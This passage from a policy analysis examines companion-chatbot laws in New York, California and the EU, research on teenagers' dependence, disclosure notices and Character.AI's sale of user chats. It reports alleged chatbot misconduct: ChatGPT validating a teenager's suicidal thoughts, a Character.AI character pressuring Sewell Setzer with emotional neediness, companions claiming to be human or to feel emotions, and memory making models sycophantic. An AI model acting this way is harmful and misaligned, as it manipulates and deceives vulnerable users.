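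Supporters also point to deaths. An analysis of *AB 1064*, an earlier bill in the California Legislature, describes a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine. The suit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and coached him in ending his life. The analysis also reproduces messages between another teenager, Sewell Setzer, and a Character.AI character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. When he wrote that he wanted to be free from himself, the character told him not to talk like that and added, "I would die if I lost you." It urged him to "come home" on the night he died by suicide.

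Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) describes claims that Character.AI contributed to several teenagers' suicides and encouraged others to be violent towards their families. *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots from giving legal, medical* reports that Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits in January 2026. The settlements left the claims untested in court. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

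Setzer's exchange is a good reason to restrict displays of need. The character tried to discourage him from hurting himself by telling him that its own survival depended on his. Clauses (a), (b) and (c) would apply to that reply. The case for the memory clause is weaker. A long relationship may have made the words matter more to him, but the published messages do not show what the character had stored or whether forgetting would have protected him. Clauses (i) and (j), on self-harm and on discouraging outside help, address the allegations in Raine's case more directly than a limit on memory does.

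### Vagueness, age checks and free speech

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) raises the same question about encouragement and flattery. The attorney general could answer some of these questions through regulations. But companies have about two months after the signing before the law takes effect, and clause (h) lets the attorney general add further restrictions.

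Some of the Business Council's other complaints no longer apply because legislators removed the earlier version's ban on chatbots using "I" and "me" and its provision allowing private lawsuits.

Age checks affect adults as well as children. The Business Council argues that they require companies to collect sensitive data about everybody, which creates a security risk. The duty to delete that data reduces the risk only if companies comply, which users can't easily check. In the think-tank report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) calls age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans ineffective ideas borrowed from social media rules, and recommends parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

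The Business Council also says that mandatory age checks raise constitutional concerns. Part of the problem is that the law restricts many replies that are lawful to write, and does so because of what they express. Adults who refuse an age check may lose access to these replies too. Defenders can answer that the state is regulating the design of a product for children. That argument is more convincing for restricting a chatbot's false claim to feel pain than for restricting an opinion about a novel that a 17-year-old has asked for. A court would probably have to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech and, if so, whose speech it is.

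### What teenagers wrote about their companions

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied how teenagers describe relying too much on chatbots. They collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and used keywords to narrow these to 9,884. They then used a language model to identify posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, based on clues such as stated ages and mentions of teachers or exams. Removing duplicates and very short posts left 5,608.

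The model then extracted passages about matters such as attachment, distress and difficulty stopping. The researchers kept a passage only if it matched the original post word for word, which left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped these by meaning. Two researchers read examples from each group, discarded or merged some groups, and sorted the remaining 53 topics into seven themes.

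The most common theme was the moral, social and academic harms of dependence, which appeared in 44% of the 3,930 posts. The next, AI as emotional support that is always available, appeared in 40%. These figures do not show how common either experience is among teenagers, because both the keywords and the instructions to the model favoured posts about dependence. The ages are also guesses. In a check of 1,000 posts, 95% of those the model labelled as relevant to teenagers were relevant, but it missed about a quarter of the relevant posts. The software did not assign 38% of the quotations to any topic.

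The accounts are more useful for showing how a feature can affect someone. One user knew the chatbot was not real but still felt guilty about pursuing somebody at school, because doing so seemed to hurt it. This supports New York's decision to restrict displays of feeling as well as false claims to be human. Other accounts show what users could lose under the restrictions. One user practised romantic conversations with a character before telling a crush how they felt, and another tried out different pronouns. Clauses (a) and (b) would probably prevent the romantic practice, since the character had to play a human partner.

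Users also said they had to work to preserve their characters' memory. They reminded characters of forgotten details, saved prompts and copied old conversations to new accounts. Some could not recover chats they valued, while others worried that the company was keeping data they wanted deleted. One stopped using a platform after it asked for a face scan to prove their age.

### Memory that users control

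Namvarpour and colleagues propose letting users inspect, correct, delete, export or transfer a companion's memories, or reset the relationship. A layer of software around the language model, which they call a "companion harness", would enforce these choices. It would also select only memories relevant to the conversation, record why it had kept them, and check replies for jealousy, neediness or pressure on the user to stay.

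This design handles the peanut allergy much better than New York's rule. The girl could keep the allergy in memory, delete what she said about a quarrel with her mother, and correct an outdated entry. It would also address the complaint that companies alone decide which memories to keep.

However, a teenager who already depends on a companion may be the least likely to limit its memory. Control over memory could also strengthen the bond if the user spends hours curating a shared past, and Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that greater ownership might intensify attachment. They also want the harness to detect signs of dependence over time, which would require it to analyse the private conversations that users may want it to forget. Nobody has tested their design.

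The evidence does not strongly support banning all personal memory. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial with adults, memory had little effect on attachment, while a warmer manner had a clear effect. Children may respond differently. They felt closer to the robot Hero after five meetings when it remembered them, but closeness to a robot is not evidence of harm. Another reason for caution is that memory can make a chatbot more sycophantic, as Jain, Park and colleagues found with several models.

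A better rule would turn off emotional and personal memory for minors by default, while letting the chatbot use a short list of facts about allergies, accessibility needs and serious danger. The child should be able to see and correct the list. Older teenagers could choose to save more, one entry at a time, and the chatbot would regularly prompt them to review what they have kept. The company should delete old conversations after a fixed period unless the user saves them or the law requires it to keep them, because limiting how the chatbot uses them does not prevent leaks or sales. Whether this rule would reduce dependence is unknown, but it would at least avoid the most obvious danger in New York's rule.

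### California's approach

California's SB 1119 is closer to this. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine and passed it 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

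| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Simulated feeling | Ban on features that suggest human emotions | Reasonable measures to stop claims to be capable of emotion |
| Memory | No use of older health or personal information | Off by default, and a parent can turn it on |
| Exception for safety | None | Yes |
| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
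| Independent audits | None | Every two years, starting by 2029 for existing chatbots |
| Highest civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation |
| Lawsuits by families | No | Yes, if the child suffers actual harm |

California's definition of persistent memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe or to follow the user's preferences, so a chatbot could remember a child's peanut allergy and probably a request for short sentences. The law also lets companies store conversations for 16- and 17-year-olds to reopen, if the companies do not build lasting profiles from them. It appears to allow fuller memory by default for users of that age if the company can prevent that memory from weakening safety measures.

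An earlier draft included a default setting that would have permanently deleted a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). That would have left far less for a bankrupt company to sell, but it could also have destroyed conversations that a child valued or that a family needed as evidence. The final law instead requires companies to keep certain records of serious self-harm risk for at least three years, and it bans the sale of children's personal information gathered through the chatbot.

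The "reasonable measures" standard also suits language models better, because no company can guarantee every sentence a model writes. If a company's chatbot has a million conversations with minors in a year and claims to have feelings in one out of every 10,000, it fails 100 times. The company could argue in California that its precautions were reasonable, but New York's law offers no such defence. If a court counted each failure as a separate violation, the maximum penalty in New York would be $2.5 million. A strict rule gives companies a strong reason to prevent failures, but it may also lead them to make chatbots less helpful to children or exclude children entirely.

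California's standard depends on someone checking what companies do. The audits will help, but existing chatbots do not need one until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, so small companion apps may go without outside scrutiny for years. The public will see only summaries of the audit reports.

The European Union's proposed KIDS Act targets designs likely to create emotional dependency. A test based on likely effects could cover a chatbot's unfinished hints when a user says goodbye, which New York's list may miss, without stopping the chatbot from remembering a user's allergy. But regulators would need evidence of which designs make children dependent. The month-long trials of warmth and memory recruited adults, and the studies of children with robots did not measure dependence.

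## What users must be told about the machine and its memory

New York and California restrict what a companion may do with children, but for adults most laws rely on notices. Nearly all of these notices tell users only that the companion is a machine. Companies could also tell users that its expressed feelings are simulated and explain what happens to the information it stores about them. Someone who knows that a companion is a machine may still be wrong about its feelings or memory.

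### Reminders that the companion is a machine

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compared the American state laws passed by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required a similar notice since 2 August 2026.

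The rules now in force differ widely in who gets a notice and how often. The New York and California rows below come from *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

| Law | Who must be told | When | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Every user | At the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues | Customer service, internal business tools, and systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help |
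| California, adults | Users, if a reasonable person would mistake the companion for a human | No set time | Bots used only for work or customer service, limited video game characters, simple voice assistants |
| California, known minors | Every user the company knows is a minor | A disclosure, then by default a reminder at least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | The same |
| EU, Article 50 | Anyone who interacts directly with an AI | By the first interaction | Cases where it is obvious to a reasonably observant person, and some law enforcement systems |

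A woman who talks to a romantic AI companion for 45 minutes every evening should see a notice every day in New York, or about 365 a year. In Europe, the AI Act requires at most one in total. In California she may never see one, because an app that openly sells AI partners can argue that no reasonable person would be misled. Only the notice at the start matters to her, because her sessions are too short to trigger a three-hour reminder or even China's two-hour one.

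An earlier draft of California's law was closer to New York's rule. According to a state Assembly committee's analysis, it would have required a notice to all users at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that. The final law kept the three-hour reminder only for known minors, so a 15-year-old whom the company believes to be 25 falls under the adult rule. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test. The firm suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway, since users can sue. Someone injured by a violation can claim actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the rule, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

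New York's notice reaches more people, but its definition of a companion has a large gap. The definition covers only systems that do all three of the following: retain information from earlier sessions to personalise the relationship, ask emotional questions unprompted, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could therefore switch off persistent memory, keep a companion that begs users to stay, and argue that the notice requirement no longer applies. The exemption for tools designed and marketed mainly for efficiency could also cover a general assistant, even one that many people confide in. California's exemption is narrower because it covers only bots used solely for such purposes.

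A companion can also contradict the notice. When Phillips asked companions whether they were human, a second one on Nastia replied that it was "fully flesh and blood". A character on Kindroid said it was mostly human, while the chatbot Pi said it was an AI. Phillips teaches law in Britain, so the American rules may not have applied to these conversations, and the apps may have shown a notice elsewhere on the screen. But New York's 2025 law regulates the notice, not the character's answer. From 2027, Washington's law will require companies to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to any user that they are human. That seems more useful than another banner, since someone who asks directly is more likely to be unsure.

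### Does telling people work?

A single clear notice that the replies come from a machine can correct a user who believes a person is typing them. Legislators also hope that repeated notices will stop people from becoming too attached, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

An early experiment suggests that people can enjoy a machine's false claims about itself without feeling cheated. In *Engagement vs. Deceit*, Bickmore, Schulman and Yin (2009) gave users an animated exercise counsellor, similar to Laura, that told them stories from a human life. One group heard the stories in the first person, as if the character had lived them, while the other heard them as stories about somebody else. The first group used and enjoyed the system more, and did not rate the character as more dishonest.

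These users knew they had signed up to talk to a computer character, so many probably took its past as fiction, as Valerie's visitors presumably did with her hopes of becoming a lounge singer. The finding on dishonesty should not reassure regulators much, because dishonesty ratings pick up only the deception people notice, and someone who was completely taken in would have rated the character as honest. The finding on use is more worrying, because it gives companies a commercial reason to invent childhoods for their companions.

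Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, found that replies written by an AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, companions relieved loneliness mainly by making people feel heard, so labeling a companion as an AI might weaken the comfort it gives as well as the bond.

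But that experiment concerned the source of a reply from a stranger. It does not show how people respond to reading the same disclosure for the 180th time, after six months of knowing that their companion is an AI. They learn nothing new from it and may stop noticing it.

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial knew throughout that they were talking to an AI, yet a warmer manner still made them more attached. This shows that attachment can grow without any confusion about what the companion is. It doesn't prove that reminders have no effect, since everyone in the trial had the same knowledge.

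### Could a reminder hurt?

Linnea Laestadius, who led the study of Replika users' forum posts, and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that mandatory reminders that a chatbot is not human may do harm. They doubt that people become attached because they have forgotten they are talking to a machine. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them. Since confiding tends to strengthen a bond, a reminder could encourage the attachment it is meant to prevent. It could also hurt isolated users who feel that only the chatbot listens to them.

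One of the users who donated chat histories to Nguyen and colleagues expressed this kind of pain without being prompted by a banner. While describing personal difficulties to the companion, the user wrote of feeling sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". This user already knew the companion was an AI, and a notice saying so might have made them feel worse. The sadness might also have eventually led them to look for company elsewhere, which is what supporters of reminders want. One message is not enough to tell which outcome is more common.

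Hwang and colleagues provide some support for the argument about confiding. They found that telling a companion more about oneself can go along with greater dependence on it, though researchers usually treat such disclosure as healthy in human relationships. This finding is a correlation, and no one in the study was randomly assigned to receive reminders.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo make a plausible case, but it is not an experimental result. It is a good reason to time notices carefully, but it does not justify abolishing them. A reminder that appears just after someone has written about wanting to die could feel like a rejection. New York's law requires a notice "at least" every three hours, so a company may show it early, during a calmer part of the conversation.

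New York's law also makes it possible to measure the effect of reminders. It came into force in November 2025, while neighbouring New Jersey is not among the twelve states with a companion law. Researchers could compare loneliness, time spent on companions and contact with friends in the two states before and after that date, especially among people who live alone. The comparison would fail if companies showed the same notice to everyone in the country, which may be easier than checking where each user lives. A better test would be a randomised trial that assigned existing users to no reminder, a daily reminder or one every three hours, and followed them for several months.

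### Why people grow attached to something they know is a machine

People can find a companion comforting even when they know it is an AI. A notice telling them so does not make it less available or patient.

For some users, part of a chatbot's appeal is that it is a machine, so telling them it is not human confirms what attracted them to it. In one account collected by Namvarpour and colleagues, a teenager describes the chatbot as a therapist, friend and partner that would "never ask for anything in return". Another user valued getting support without waiting for permission or an appointment. Human friends have needs and bad days, and a young person who feels like a burden may prefer a listener they cannot burden.

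Other users accept that the companion is a machine but think it has a will of its own. Hwang and colleagues concluded that this perceived agency, along with human-like features, helps build the bond. Users who perceived more agency also tended to think about the companion more, need more of it, and feel worse without it, three patterns that psychologists associate with addiction. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed in a companion may attribute more agency to it.

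*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, a 2026 study of human-like chatbots, notes that users can know a chatbot is programmed and still attribute intentions to it. It lists demonstrations of memory among the cues that lead them to do this, along with language and emotional responsiveness. If a companion brings up Maya without being asked, the user may well feel that it chose to. A notice that the companion is "not human" does not address that impression, but an explanation of how it came to mention Maya might.

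### "Not human" does not mean "has no feelings"

New York requires a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. This does not contradict a companion's claim to be lonely, since most people believe that dogs have feelings without being human. A chatbot on the app Nomi, for example, acknowledged to Phillips that it was a Nomi and then said it was aware of its own existence and experienced emotions. A user could believe the required notice and still conclude that the companion is a new kind of being.

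None of the notices in force in December 2026 clearly corrects this:

| Law | The companion is a machine | Its feelings are simulated | How the company uses its memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Yes, repeatedly | No | No |
| California SB 243 | Sometimes for adults, always for known minors | No | No |
| European Union | Yes, unless obvious | No | Yes, under data protection law |

Users usually feel guilty because they suppose the machine has feelings. The Replika users who worried about neglecting their companion only needed to believe it would suffer, not that it was a person. Sparrow's complaint that a robot pet deceives its owner is also about the pet's supposed affection, since nobody mistook AIBO for a real dog.

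Three American advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, raised related concerns in a January 2025 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. They alleged that Luka had marketed Replika deceptively, with unsupported claims about its health benefits, and had designed it to make users emotionally dependent. If these allegations are true, a line of text saying that Replika is an AI would not solve either problem. A company that advertises a companion as caring, as Luka did, should not be able to disclaim that promise by displaying such a notice.

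A notice about feelings should be concrete, because a general statement about consciousness invites an argument the company cannot settle. It could say, "Your companion writes 'I missed you' because those words fit the conversation. It was not waiting for you while you were away." That is accurate for an ordinary language-model companion, whatever philosophers decide about machine minds. Companies whose software sends unprompted messages could add that a schedule or a program triggers them.

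The best time for this notice is probably when the supposed feeling is about to affect a decision. If a user writes that he is cancelling dinner because the companion would be lonely, the software could tell him that it won't be lonely. This would target the notice better than a timer, but the company would have to detect such remarks in private conversations. It should also test whether users find the correction helpful or cruel. It would be simpler to stop the companion from saying that it gets lonely.

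### What users should know about memory

New York's law defines companion systems partly by their memory, but neither it nor California's SB 243 requires companies to tell users about that memory. Yet users are less able to work out the facts about memory for themselves than anything else about the system. After a month of conversations, most people will have a fair idea that they are talking to software, but they cannot tell from the conversations whether the company keeps their words for a year, lets employees read them or trains new models on them.

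The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation goes further, requiring companies to tell people why they use personal data, who receives it, and how long they will keep it or how they will decide that. In April 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined Luka €5 million under these rules, two years after an order from the authority had led the company to change Replika. The authority found that in February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of people's data, that its privacy policy was inadequate in several respects, and that it had no system for checking ages, although Luka said minors could not use the app. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had developed and trained the language model behind Replika.

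The Italian case shows both the strength and the limits of the European approach. The regulator could act without proving that anyone had become dependent, because companies owe every user an explanation. But it imposed the fine more than two years after the failings. A privacy policy can also comply with the law and still be so long and dull that a lonely person setting up a companion is unlikely to read it.

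A short notice would work better when the system first saves something sensitive. If a user writes that Maya is in hospital, a label beside the message could say that the app has saved this fact, that it will stay until the user deletes it, and whether the company will use it for training. The label should come from the company, because a companion's "I'll always remember that" is a promise of affection that doesn't explain how the data is stored.

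The notice should also cover what the company infers about users. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), Character.AI gave risk scores to users it had flagged and stored the scores with their chats. Such a score may help protect someone in danger, but the user did not write it and may not know it exists, and it could be embarrassing or wrong.

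Other people may also read what a user writes, and for a teenager the most important of them may be a parent. Lecher reports that California's new law for minors will require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. An alert could save a life, but children should be told about this rule beforehand, because a child who learns of it only after a parent has been alerted may not confide in anyone again. Some children might write less if they knew, so they should also be told where to get confidential help.

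### Who owns the conversations when a company is sold

Character.AI's bankruptcy has made the question of ownership urgent. The company built its business on long-running conversations and stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). When it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, it told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that its privacy policy still protected their information and that they could delete their accounts or export their data. It also announced there that it was for sale, but its answer to "What happens to user data and chats?" did not mention that a buyer might get them.

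The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on which data the company could sell and on what terms. Most states made the same request. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, and on 30 October the judge encouraged it to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, as *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) recounts.

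In mid-November Character.ai signed a contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm created days earlier. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the contract required that the chats move without fresh consent, and it said the company's assurances about privacy, consent and age checks would expire when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitment in the contract about privacy or safety after the sale.

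Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C. objected on 23 November. They said the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists and physicians. The buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could resell it. The states also quoted the privacy policy in which the company had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

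The company and the states may both be reading the policy correctly. A company can promise not to trade in user data and still reserve the right to transfer it when the whole company is sold. But an ordinary user who reads "we do not sell" will not expect their data to be included in an auction. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, described bankruptcy as a chance to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", according to EPIC's *AI Weekly*. Phillips compares the case with that of 23andMe, the genetic testing company that filed for bankruptcy while holding its customers' DNA data.

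The terms improved somewhat at the auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company reported that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The company denied that it was selling to a data buyer, since the new owner plans to keep the service running. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, backs the buyer. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete it around the end of the month.

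Excluding minors' accounts is an improvement, but it depends on the company knowing who is a minor. It may also fail to protect people who were minors when they used the service but are now adults. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025 (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*), but someone who confided in a character at 16 may now be 18 and hold an adult account. The company did not say in its announcement whether such early conversations would be included in the sale, or whether it would delete the accounts it does not transfer. The buyer is also getting the company's AI models. If Character.AI trained them on users' chats, deleting an account now will not undo that.

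Blocking the transfer of all chats would not be a good solution either, because a buyer that received the app without the histories could offer attached users only a companion with no memory of them. In their objection, the states largely overlook these users' interest in the transfer.

Users could make this choice for themselves. Before a sale closes, the company should tell each user who the buyer is and what rules will bind it, then offer to transfer the history, export it or delete it. The company also needs a default for people who don't answer. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users in all, so at least nine million of the 21 million American accounts were probably idle in a typical month. Owners of idle accounts gain nothing from a transfer and may have forgotten what they wrote, so the default for them should be deletion after a warning. Active users who don't answer could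 keep their companion under the old privacy promises until they decide.
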